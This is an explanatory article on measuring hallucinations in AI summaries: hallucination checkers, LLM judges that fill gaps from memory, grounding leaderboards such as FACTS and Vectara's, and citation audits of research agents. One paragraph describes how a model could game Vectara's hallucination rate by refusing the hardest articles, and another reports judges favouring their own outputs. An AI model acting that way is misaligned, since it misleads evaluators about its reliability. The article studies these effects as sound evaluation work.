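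Trained classifiers learn from labelled pairs of sources and claims. Human labels are scarce, so MiniCheck used GPT-4 to write unsupported examples for training. Vectara's HHEM is smaller than MiniCheck, and its open version has 110 million parameters. Its training data included RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which annotators marked the hallucinations. Patronus AI's Lynx is a much larger language model, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned to give a yes-or-no verdict.

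A general-purpose language model can do the same job by following written instructions, without special training. Ding and colleagues compared the two approaches on VeriGray and gave the general-purpose models its label definitions. Recall and precision in the table are for detecting unfaithful sentences.

| Checker | Type | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck 7B | Trained | 60.8% | 25.7% | 55.4% |
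| Lynx 8B | Trained | 61.7% | 37.0% | 34.8% |
| Lynx 70B | Trained | 66.1% | 38.7% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 79.3% | 64.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | Prompted | 82.5% | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5 with retrieval | Prompted | 83.6% | 72.0% | 75.0% |

MiniCheck missed about three in four unfaithful sentences, while GPT-5 missed fewer than three in ten. In the last row, GPT-5 also received excerpts from web pages to help it recognize outside knowledge. The annotators had collected these pages while labelling the data, so an ordinary web search would probably help less.

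Trained checkers can still outperform models given only instructions when the material is similar to their training data. *SIRIN* (2026) reports AUROCs of 91.8 to 93.5 (on a scale of 100) on RAGTruth for a model with 4 billion parameters after fine-tuning on labelled examples. GPT-5.4-mini, given only instructions, scored 82.0 to 88.8. Much smaller fine-tuned models scored only 62 to 63 on summaries. Training a checker may therefore be worthwhile for a user who has many labelled summaries like the ones to be checked, but a score on one collection is weak evidence of how a checker will perform on another.

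### Showing the judge human labels

FaithJudge, developed by Tamber and colleagues, gives a language model other summaries of the same article, in which people have marked and explained the hallucinations, before it judges a new one. The test used FaithBench, a collection of hard cases by Bao and colleagues on which detectors were originally only around 50% accurate. For each summary, the model was given the labels for the other nine summaries of that article.

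FaithJudge, which gives the judge model examples, reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. Without the examples, o3-mini scored 68.8% with the better of two prompts. FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones. It caught more hallucinations when given more examples.

These figures leave out the summaries that annotators called benign or questionable. When Tamber and colleagues counted those as hallucinated, the gain was smaller, from 65.2% to 77.6%.

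In one verdict, FaithJudge flagged two subtle errors in Grok-3's summary of a news article. The article described a chemical as "reportedly carcinogenic", and the summary dropped "reportedly". The summary also said that a plant was relocated from the city of Xiamen, but the article said that officials had planned to build it there before protests led them to put it elsewhere.

FaithJudge requires someone to first label several summaries of the same document. This is practical for its intended use, comparing many models on a fixed set of articles. But for a contract that one person will summarize once, labelling nine summaries would take far longer than checking the one summary needed.

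### Results from 2026

Much recent work uses LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines 11 human-labelled datasets. Its annotators count a claim as unsupported if the document does not entail it, even if the claim is true. The leaderboard's top models are now *decision models*, which read a source and a claim and return a probability without writing any text. The best of them, nimble-v4-max, averaged 79.45% balanced accuracy as of November 2026. GauntletScore reached 79.51%, which Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells it, describe as statistically indistinguishable from that result. GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones.

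*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared the decision model Jev with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from the same benchmark.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims passed | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | 74.1% | 13.1% | $10.70 |
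| Jev, with uncertain claims passed to GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |

Jev and GPT-6 Astra have almost the same balanced accuracy, but Jev passed far more unsupported claims and rejected fewer supported ones. The middle column matters more for keeping outside material out of a summary. Combining the two checkers saved money, though sending the same share of claims to GPT-6 Astra at random worked about as well as choosing the uncertain ones.

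These results do not show that GPT-6 Astra is a worse checker than the leaderboard's best. They are not comparable with the leaderboard's results, because the same version of Jev scores 78.7% there, over five points more than in this sample. Do Rosario and Atef also told the model not to write out its reasoning, and they did not test a prompt that invited it to.

Checkers with similar scores often flag different claims. Godbole and Jia compared a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck with GPT-4-turbo. The two models' average scores were about a point apart, but on five of 14 datasets, both models flagged fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. Godbole and Jia also found that checkers rely on wording shared with the source. On summaries and long answers that copied heavily from the source, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims. A summary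 that copies a sentence about the sixth jacket and adds three words about Columbus is therefore one of the harder cases.

Testing a checker on your own documents need not take long. For *Averaging Bias*, an annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing the models' labels. Qwen3-32B's labels differed from the annotator's on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, while those of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B differed on up to 29%.

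### Long sources and claims that join passages

Taking the maximum score over passages assumes that one passage can support the whole claim. The claim "On the day Villegas made two holes-in-one, a 75-year-old made one as well" depends on two passages. Passage B reports Villegas's two holes-in-one, and passage A gives Nicklaus's age. Each passage supports only half of the claim, so both may score low and the claim may fail, even though the full text supports it.

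Godbole and Jia measured this effect by running the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on long documents twice, once whole and once in pieces of about 500 tokens. They looked at claims whose wording matched the whole document better than any single piece. On eight of 11 datasets, splitting the documents changed more than 10% of the verdicts on these claims from supported to unsupported. Fewer than 5% changed in the other direction.

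Giving the checker all the documents at once avoids the cuts but can make its verdict depend on their order, which should make no difference to whether they support a claim. Wan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on a collection of news articles was 52.2% in random order and 60.0% when the articles most similar to the summary came first. Averaged over eight collections, GPT-4o scored 64.1% with the full text and 63.3% when it checked each document separately and the highest result was used. Wan and colleagues recommend the second method because order can't affect it, but it again has trouble with claims that combine information from several documents.

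A checker could test a claim against each document separately, and combine passages only if the claim fails against every document. It would then test the claim against the two or three most relevant passages together, so that it can connect their information without searching a long text.

Newer checkers do better on long sources, although length still seems to matter. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 81.0% for sources under 200 words and 77.4% for those of 800 words or more. Part of that difference may be because the mix of datasets varies with source length.

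Sources that disagree pose another problem. If one article dates the sixth jacket to 1986 and another to 1985, a summary can give either year and pass, because the maximum score ignores the article that contradicts it. Wan and colleagues included a collection of news summaries that focuses on conflicting reports. On these summaries, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 57.4% with the full text and 53.0% with the maximum score. MiniCheck's was 49.3% with the maximum score, about the same as guessing. A procedure for several sources should therefore record contradictions as well as support.

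More specific instructions may also help. *LOOMSUM* (2026), which covers reports that mix text and tables, has its judge separately assess a claim's number, its analysis and the relation between them. A number counts as correct only if it belongs to the right quantity, organization, period and unit, and causal wording needs stronger evidence than two things happening together. This approach is well suited to catching the mistake about Villegas, because "two" and "record" are both in the passage and only their relation is wrong.

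### When the judge already knows the fact

A language model used as a judge can draw on facts it learned in training. If it learned that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, it may treat a passage about Nicklaus's six green jackets as support for the sentence "Nicklaus won the Masters six times". The judge has then supplied the missing fact without flagging that the passage omits it. A judge trained on much the same text as the summarizer will also tend to have learned the same facts, so it is least reliable where the summarizer is most likely to add outside information.

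Ding and colleagues' results fit this description. Their balanced accuracy figures exclude the sentences they labelled out-dependent, meaning those that need outside knowledge, so GPT-5's 82.5% does not measure how well it detects imported claims. When they scored each label separately, every prompted model found few of the out-dependent sentences and mostly labelled the rest as supported, even though it had been given the definition of out-dependent. Supplying web pages made GPT-5's out-dependent verdicts more precise but did not help it find more of these sentences.

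Out-dependent sentences can make a pass much less reliable. GPT-5's scores imply that of every 100 sentences in VeriGray, it would pass about 70 supported ones and 4 unfaithful ones, so about 6% of those passes would be wrong. If it also passed the out-dependent sentences, of which there are about 9, about 16% of the sentences it passed would lack support in the document. The true share is between 6% and 16%.

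FaithJudge also often passes claims that world knowledge supports but the source does not. It judged 50 of 84 FaithBench summaries consistent even though each contained a hallucination. The worst hallucination in each of the 84 was benign, which usually meant that world knowledge supported it. When FaithJudge could choose "benign" as a label, it did so for only 10 of them.

Low recall alone doesn't prove that a judge is drawing on memory, because carelessness could also cause it. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for reliance on memory more directly. They asked models to label a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and to cite the sentences they relied on. Then they deleted those sentences and asked again. A judge that relies on the evidence should then answer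 that it lacks enough information. On claims about Wikipedia articles, Llama-3.1-8B kept 56% of its original accuracy after losing the evidence it had cited, GPT-4o-mini kept 45% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept 25%.

Memory need not explain all of this persistence, because a document may contain other sentences that support the claim. After four rounds of deletion, Gemini kept less than 2% of its accuracy, so leftover evidence may account for much of its first result. Llama kept 32% and GPT-4o-mini kept 22%, which is harder to explain without memory.

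Other experiments test judges on text that conflicts with their own knowledge. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), judges compared answers with a supplied reference answer. They became less accurate when a different reference replaced the original, but the loss almost disappeared if the replacement matched the judge's prior knowledge. *Task Matters* (2025) found that GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge when it acted as a judge, and suggests from GPT-5.2's behavior that the problem may be worse in stronger models. This evidence is indirect for summaries, because a passage that omits Nicklaus's birthplace does not conflict with the judge's knowledge. If anything, a judge should fill in a missing fact more readily than it overrules a contradictory one.

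Sometimes the judge's instructions allow the error. The faithfulness prompt in *WinSyn* (2026) has the judge mark "common knowledge or trivially true statements" as supported, and the one in *HalluScan* (2026) has it assess claims against the supplied context "and general knowledge". These instructions make sense for a tool that looks for falsehoods, but a judge following either prompt correctly could still accept the birthplace.

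### Remedies for a judge that knows too much

Removing such wording from the prompt is an easy improvement, but the VeriGray results suggest that instructions alone are not enough. Requiring a quotation is better. *The Warrant Gap* accepts evidence only if it appears word for word in the source and entails the full claim. A simple text search can enforce the first condition, which stops a judge from approving the birthplace by citing a sentence that isn't in the source. The second condition still depends on the judge, which could quote the line about the sixth green jacket as proof of six Masters titles.

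Deng and colleagues' deletion test can also check individual verdicts. If a judge still passes a claim after the passage it cited is deleted, and no other passage supports the claim, the verdict can't be based on the evidence. The claim may still be well supported, but someone else has to confirm it.

Training works better, at least on short factual claims. Deng and colleagues used a method called REAL to train Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of examples, one with the evidence and one without it. For the example without evidence, the correct answer was "not enough information". After training, the model kept less than 1% of its accuracy when its cited evidence was removed, and its accuracy with the evidence present rose from 83.1% to 95.7%. On claims about science, climate and Covid-19, which were not in its training, it kept between 4% and 8% of its accuracy when the evidence was removed.

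Ordinary fine-tuning, which never showed the model a case with the evidence missing, made the problem much worse. That model was about as accurate with the evidence present, but it kept 89% of its accuracy without it. However, REAL was less accurate on climate claims, at 74.9% against 84.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues did not test REAL on summaries.

A user who can't retrain the judge can set a stricter standard for accepting sentences. Ding and colleagues tried accepting only sentences that GPT-5 with retrieval labelled as explicitly supported. These made up over 60% of the sentences, with a hallucination rate below 4%. A person would then read the rest, which is still a lot of work, but those are the sentences most likely to contain outside knowledge.

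### What a pass certifies

A pass means that the source probably supports the claim, by this checker's standard of support. This depends on the splitter having kept the claim's meaning and the search having found the right passages, as well as on the assumptions behind any detector's error rate. The error rate for imported claims needs to be measured separately. One way is to add true facts that the source omits, such as Nicklaus's birthplace, to some test summaries and count how many the checker passes.

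A pass certifies nothing about origin, because the checker receives no information about how the summarizer produced the claim.

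## What do grounding benchmarks say about current models?

A *grounding benchmark* gives many models the same documents and requests, then uses a judge, such as an entailment checker, to measure how often each model's responses go beyond the documents. A low failure rate is a good reason to choose one model over another. It is weaker evidence about any particular summary, partly because the rate also depends on the documents, the judge and the method of counting.

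### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding with 1,719 examples. Each consists of a document, a request about it and an instruction to answer from the document alone. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example whose document describes a robot that cleans skyscraper windows. The user asks how such robots work and what they mean for the people who do the job now. The instruction ends, "Do not rely on external knowledge or sources."

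Hired annotators wrote the requests, which call for long answers and include summaries, question answering and rewriting. The documents come from the web and cover fields such as finance, medicine and law. The longest has 32,000 tokens, but the average is 2,500, so most are a few pages long. The team excluded requests that need mathematics, complex reasoning or expert knowledge. It published 860 of the examples and kept 859 private, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test.

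Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge every response. A response passes only if the prompt supports every claim in it, apart from remarks, such as greetings, that need no support. The final score is the average of the three judges' pass rates.

Jacovi and colleagues tested seven versions of the judges' instructions on 402 responses that people had already labelled. The version they chose for Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o forbids using world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial". Even with the best instructions, the judges accepted many ungrounded responses.

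| Judge | Ungrounded responses accepted | Grounded responses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% |

A model's score depends heavily on which model judges it. Before any adjustment, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 88% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses to the public prompts, while GPT-4o accepted 73% of them.

The judges also check whether each response answers the request. Without this check, a model could score well by writing almost nothing. For example, if it were asked to summarize the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a detailed report, it could reply that wind energy is clean but has some challenges. A response that fails this check counts as inaccurate, even if it is fully grounded.

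The check is lenient because it disqualifies a response only if all three judges agree. Judging by the published error rates, GPT-4o caught only about 19% of the inadequate responses in a test set of 450, so the panel can't have caught more than that. Disqualification lowered the models' scores by 1% to 5%. Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental then ranked first with 83.6%.

### What version 2 changed

Google DeepMind released version 2 in December 2025 as part of its *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, now holds the private examples, tests the models and publishes the results. Version 2 keeps the prompts from version 1 but revises the judges' instructions and replaces the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, *The FACTS Leaderboard*, 2025).

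The suite also includes a test called FACTS Parametric, in which models answer trivia questions from memory. These are the scores of ten of the 15 models in the published results:

| Model | Grounding v2 | Answering from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
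| Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking | 61.8% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 51.5% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | 20.5% |

The grounding scores have margins of error of two to three points. Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored about five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro still ranked first overall because the headline FACTS Score averages grounding with three other tests, including the memory test. The grounding column is therefore a better guide than the headline score for choosing a model to summarize documents.

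As of March 2026, GPT-5.2 led Kaggle's grounding leaderboard with 76.17%, according to the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko. Models have changed a good deal since then, and an old score is a poor guide to how a model's successor will perform, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 scored far apart.

Scores from the two versions of FACTS Grounding are not comparable either. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page, which collects developers' self-reported results, lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the original benchmark. The released model scored 74.2% on version 2. The preview may have differed slightly from the final model, but both versions used the same prompts, so stricter judging probably explains most of the drop.

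### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard tests only summarization. Vectara gives each model an article and tells it to summarize "using only the information in the given passage", without inferring anything or using its internal knowledge. The summary may be at most a fifth as long as the article. The commercial version of HHEM, Vectara's own checker, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5.

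The company sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, and it recommended both at the end of its announcement of the new leaderboard. It therefore has a commercial interest in high hallucination rates, though that doesn't make the ranking wrong.

Vectara's leaderboard used 1,000 articles for its first two years. By 2025 the best models' scores were too close together for the test to separate them well. Late that year Vectara replaced the articles with 7,731 new ones, of up to 32,000 tokens each, from fields including law, medicine, finance and technology. It classed about half as highly complex. One of the easier samples is a news article about panic attacks. A harder one, from a media processor's manual, explains how the device reads 16 pins at startup and what each group of pins controls.

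Vectara reran many of the models from the old leaderboard and found much higher hallucination rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%.

The models had not become worse, so the increase must come from the test. The harder articles are the most likely cause, since rates were consistently higher for complex articles than for simple ones and tended to rise with length. But part of the increase may come from the prompt, which Vectara also changed, or from HHEM's own errors, since entailment checkers tend to make more mistakes on long sources.

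A different judge gives different numbers again. Vectara also runs a leaderboard based on FaithJudge, the method that shows a judge human-labelled examples. It covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries. Three models appear both in the FACTS version 2 results and in the rates that the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists:

| Model | Responses failing FACTS Grounding v2 | Responses failing FaithJudge |
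|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.1% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.4% | 11.9% |

GPT-4.1 ranks last of the three models on both benchmarks, with about twice the failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the rate at which it goes beyond its sources is 12% on one benchmark and 54% on the other, so comparisons between models on the same benchmark are more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

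### What RAGTruth and GaRAGe add

FACTS Grounding and Vectara's leaderboard give one verdict per response, so a user can't tell which words were unsupported. In RAGTruth, a dataset that helped train HHEM, annotators marked the exact words that the sources did not support, and distinguished claims that conflict with the sources from claims that add to them. Because people made these judgments, RAGTruth can also test the checkers that other benchmarks rely on. Its responses came from models that are now several generations old, so it is more useful for testing checkers than for ranking current models.

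GaRAGe tests how a model handles sources of uneven quality. People judged whether each passage that a search system found was relevant to the question. A model can lose marks for using an irrelevant passage, even if it repeats the passage accurately. An ordinary support check would miss this fault, because the passage does support the claim. Some questions have no adequate passage, so the model should decline to answer. The models tested at the benchmark's release usually answered anyway.

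### Other reasons for a good score

Models may have seen many of the FACTS documents in training, because the documents come from the web. Jacovi and colleagues reply that the requests are new, that pretraining does not teach a model to use only a given document, and that the comparison is fair because all the leading models trained on web data. These are reasonable arguments for using the benchmark to rank models, although some models may have memorized more of the documents than others.

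Grounding benchmark scores are a weaker guide to how a model will handle unpublished documents. A model that has memorized a company's published annual report can state the revenue correctly without reading the figure in the prompt, and a judge will rightly find the claim supported. The model cannot rely on memory this way with an unpublished contract. Tighidet and colleagues used fictitious articles and found that models reason less well about unfamiliar content. Keeping the test private does not solve this problem, because the private FACTS prompts also use web documents. Vectara's articles are private too, but its two samples come from a news site and a published manual.

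A longer summary has more chances to include an unsupported claim. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being unsupported, then on average 4.9% of five-claim summaries will contain at least one, compared with 18.2% of 20-claim summaries. The model that writes the shorter summaries will look much more reliable, although its claims are no better. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length, so readers can check for this. The effect may also help explain why longer articles have higher failure rates, since summaries can be up to one fifth of the article's length.

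Vectara's hallucination rate does not penalize a model for copying sentences from the article or reward it for choosing the important points. The FACTS check on whether a response answers the request should catch the emptiest responses, but a few well-chosen copied sentences could pass.

Vectara's prompt lets a model decline to summarize an article with missing or insufficient content. Refusals don't count towards the hallucination rate, so a model can lower its rate by refusing the hardest articles. Suppose a model would produce 80 faulty summaries of 1,000 articles, a rate of 8%. If it refuses 50 articles, including 40 of those 80, its rate falls to 40 out of 950, or 4.2%. Vectara guards against this by publishing each model's answer rate and by limiting its chart of the top 25 to models that answer at least 95% of the time, a threshold the model in this example would just meet.

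Language models tend to favour their own writing. In the first version of FACTS Grounding, judges rated their own responses about 3% higher on average than other models' responses. That version reduced the effect by averaging over judges from three companies. The second version uses judges only from Google and OpenAI, which also made the four models with the highest grounding scores. Favouritism is unlikely to be the main reason those models lead, since the best Claude model is about seven points behind fourth place and four other OpenAI models are far behind the top four. But a 3% advantage could change the order of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose scores are within a point of each other.

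The FACTS benchmark uses judges that share knowledge with the models they grade. One of its two judges is now GPT-5, which missed most of the out-dependent sentences in VeriGray. FACTS therefore probably undercounts claims imported from outside the source, even though its instructions forbid them.

### Correcting a rate for judge error

If a judge's error rates are known, a short calculation can correct a measured failure rate for their average effect. Epidemiologists do the same when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is.

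GPT-5's results on VeriGray provide an example. Its recall was 71%, and its balanced accuracy of 82.5% implies a *specificity* of 94%, the share of faithful sentences that it passed. Suppose it now flags 10% of the sentences in a new collection. If $t$ is the true share of unfaithful sentences, the flags consist of the unfaithful sentences it catches and the faithful ones it flags by mistake:

$$0.10 = 0.71\,t + 0.06\,(1 - t)$$

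Solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{0.10 - 0.06}{0.71 - 0.06} \approx 0.062$$

The true rate of unfaithful sentences is about 6%, or about 62 in 1,000. GPT-5 would flag 44 of those 62 but also 56 faithful ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

The estimated true rate is sensitive to the judge's specificity. The same observed rate of 10% would imply a true rate of 10.3% if specificity were 97% on the new collection, but 1.6% if it were 91%. In the original calculation, an observed rate below 6% would give a negative true rate, which is a sign that the judge's error rates have changed. These figures apply only to single sentences and exclude sentences that need outside knowledge, so they are unsuitable for correcting a leaderboard's rate for whole summaries.

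For FACTS version 2, Cheng and colleagues tested the judge models on 320 whole responses, 252 of which people had rated as grounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 83% of those as grounded and GPT-5 accepted 73%. The published precision figures imply that Gemini also accepted 51% of the 68 ungrounded responses and GPT-5 accepted 32%.

If those rates held for every model, a model that made only claims supported by the document would score about 78%, the average of 83% and 73%. A model that made an unsupported claim in every response would still score about 42%. On that scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 74.2% would mean that about 90% of its responses were grounded, and GPT-5.2's 76.17% would mean about 95%. The leading models may be close to the highest score these judges can give, in which case small differences between them mean little.

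This correction has limits, since o3 and o4-mini scored 36.2% and 29.3%, both below the supposed minimum of 42%. Disqualified responses could explain some of the shortfall, and an estimate based on 68 ungrounded responses is imprecise. The judges may also be harsher on some models' writing than on others'. A correction that assumes the judges' error rates are the same for every model can therefore mislead, and the safest remedy is to have people label a sample of each model's responses.

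### No failures in 300 summaries

Even a perfect judge leaves uncertainty, because it sees only a sample. Suppose a careful person checks 300 summaries by one model and finds no unsupported claims. If the model's true failure rate is $p$ and the summaries are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which that chance is 5%:

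$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

A model that fails on 1% of summaries would still get through 300 without a failure about one time in 20. When no summary fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of summaries, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 summaries without a failure. A single failure in 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

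An imperfect checker also raises the upper bound on the true rate of faulty summaries. If the checker catches only 71% of faulty summaries, a run of 300 with no flags is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.4%. But if its specificity is 94%, it should wrongly flag about 18 of 300 faultless summaries, so a run with no flags would suggest that the assumed error rates are wrong.

If the 300 summaries cover only 30 documents, with ten summaries of each, they may not be independent. Some documents are harder than others, so summaries of the same document may succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the sample provides only as much information as 30 independent summaries, and the limit rises to about 9.5%.

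Neither calculation can show that a particular summary is free of unsupported claims. If a law firm uses a model with a true failure rate of 1% to summarize 500 contracts, about five summaries will contain an unsupported claim. The firm can find them only by checking each summary against its contract.

The rate may not apply to the contracts. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of news articles and 10% of technical manuals. On a test set with ten news articles for every manual, its failure rate is 1%. An engineer who uses it only for manuals will see ten times the benchmark's failure rate. The sampling limit covers only documents drawn the same way as the test set, so adding more news articles would not improve the estimate for manuals. A firm that wants a rate for its own contracts has to draw the sample from them.

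## What does a citation prove about where a claim came from?

A law firm with 500 contract summaries to check would save time if each sentence cited the relevant clause. Many systems number the passages of the source and put one or more of those numbers after each sentence of the summary. A reader can then open the cited passage and judge the sentence against it. Whether the number can also show where the model found the claim depends partly on how the system produces the number.

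### Two ways to produce a citation

In one method, the model writes the citations along with the text. Its prompt contains the numbered passages, an instruction to cite them and often a couple of examples. The model draws each citation from the same probabilities $p$ as the words around it. After writing "his sixth green jacket in 1986", it predicts which passage number is likely to follow. That prediction may well depend on the passage that influenced the sentence, but the procedure doesn't require it to.

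Alternatively, the model writes its text without citations, and a search program then compares each sentence with the passages and cites the closest match. Wallat and colleagues point out that such a citation can't reflect how the model arrived at the sentence, because the program's only input from the model is the finished text.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of adding citations to ChatGPT's answers in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. They used questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. When the model had five passages in its prompt and wrote its own citations, the cited passages fully supported 73.6% of its sentences. When it answered from memory and a program added the citations afterward, the figure was 26.7%, although the answers were almost as accurate. The model had often written correct sentences that resembled none of the retrieved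 passages, so the program could not find a good match for them.

Matching can work much better than that. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four datasets, mostly using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. On the questions from Gao and colleagues, a matching system that repeatedly searched for evidence, attached it and verified it supplied 75% of the expected citations, while a model that cited as it wrote supplied 37%. On claims from a fact-checking collection, matching again supplied more citations (74% against 27%) but scored lower for correctness (75% against 94%). A reader who mainly wants something to check may therefore prefer a good matching program, though it still can't show where the model got the claim.

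### How ALCE scores citations

Gao and colleagues built ALCE, a benchmark that has become the standard way to score citations. It contains 3,000 questions from three datasets. A system must search a large collection of 100-word passages, write an answer and cite up to three passages per sentence. An entailment checker then tests whether the cited passages support each sentence. The same scoring works for summaries.

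Let $C_i$ be the set of passages that sentence $s_i$ cites. Let $\phi(P, s)$ equal 1 if the checker finds that the passages in $P$, joined together, entail $s$, and 0 otherwise. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that cite at least one passage and have $\phi(C_i, s_i) = 1$.

*Citation precision* is the share of citations that contribute to a supported sentence. A citation $c$ counts if its sentence has a recall of 1 and $c$ is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if

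$$\phi(\{c\}, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C_i \setminus \{c\}, s_i) = 1$$

In words, the passage doesn't support the sentence by itself, and the other cited passages support it without any help. (A detector's recall and precision have the same names but measure how well it finds errors.)

Suppose a search program splits the golf text into three passages. Passage J covers Nicklaus's first and sixth green jackets, passage H covers his hole-in-one at Augusta at age 75, and passage V covers the two holes-in-one Villegas made that same day. A model uses these passages to write three sentences.

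| Sentence | Passages cited | Do they support it together? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket 23 years after his first | J, V | Yes | J |
| On the day Villegas made two holes-in-one, a 75-year-old made one as well | H, V | Yes | H, V |
| Nicklaus, who was born in Columbus, Ohio, made a hole-in-one at Augusta | H | No | None |

Citation recall is 2 out of 3, or 67%, and citation precision is 3 out of 5, or 60%. V is irrelevant to the sentence about the jackets because J supports that sentence without it. H and V both count for the sentence about the 75-year-old because it needs both of them for support. The sentence about Columbus fails because no passage gives the birthplace. Its citation to H fails too, although H supports half of the sentence.

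Gao and colleagues found that the checker agreed with human annotators on 85.1% of recall judgments and 77.6% of precision judgments. The checker can't detect partial support, so it gives lower precision scores than people do.

The scores become less reliable if a system optimizes for them. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one that the checker scored highest for citation recall. On the Wikipedia questions, this raised the checker's recall score from 75.3% to 83.9%. Recall as judged by human annotators rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%, so nearly half of the apparent gain came from the checker's errors.

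### Citations in AI research reports

Research agents search the web many times and write long reports with links to their sources. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, audited reports by 14 models on 130 research queries. A parser paired each sentence with its link. If a link came at the end of a passage, the parser also paired it with the uncited sentences before it. The team then downloaded the pages and checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the sentence's facts. A language model judged topic and support after the team calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 judgments by hand.

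| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Nearly all links lead to a real page, usually about the right subject. Most failures appear only when the reader looks for the specific fact, so glancing at the page is a poor check.

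Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 lowered the share of citations that supported the facts from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic.

These figures are probably lower than ALCE's citation recall would be for the same reports. Onweller and colleagues judged each citation separately, so the sentence about Villegas and the 75-year-old would count as two failures, even though its two passages together support it. A link at the end of a passage may also apply only to the last sentence. Other audits give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search, and another on which the best system reached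 only 65% for citation quality.

A failed citation doesn't mean the model made the claim up. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of failed citations in three open-source systems, each of which has several models that pass notes to one another. On 20 research tasks, citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. For each failure, the team compared the sentence with the information given to the model that wrote it, then worked back through the chain of models until they found where the error began.

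About 31% of AI-Q's errors were statements that the model's input did not support, which would include both imported and invented claims. In the other cases, the model had the information but left out the citation, carried over only some of the citations it needed, or relied on a note that had none. About 89% of MS-Agent's errors were citation errors like these, and some of its reports cited the system's internal notes instead of web pages. TrajectoryKit ran on a much smaller model, and 95% of its errors were unsupported statements. It repeatedly attached an invented statistic to a page that didn't contain it.

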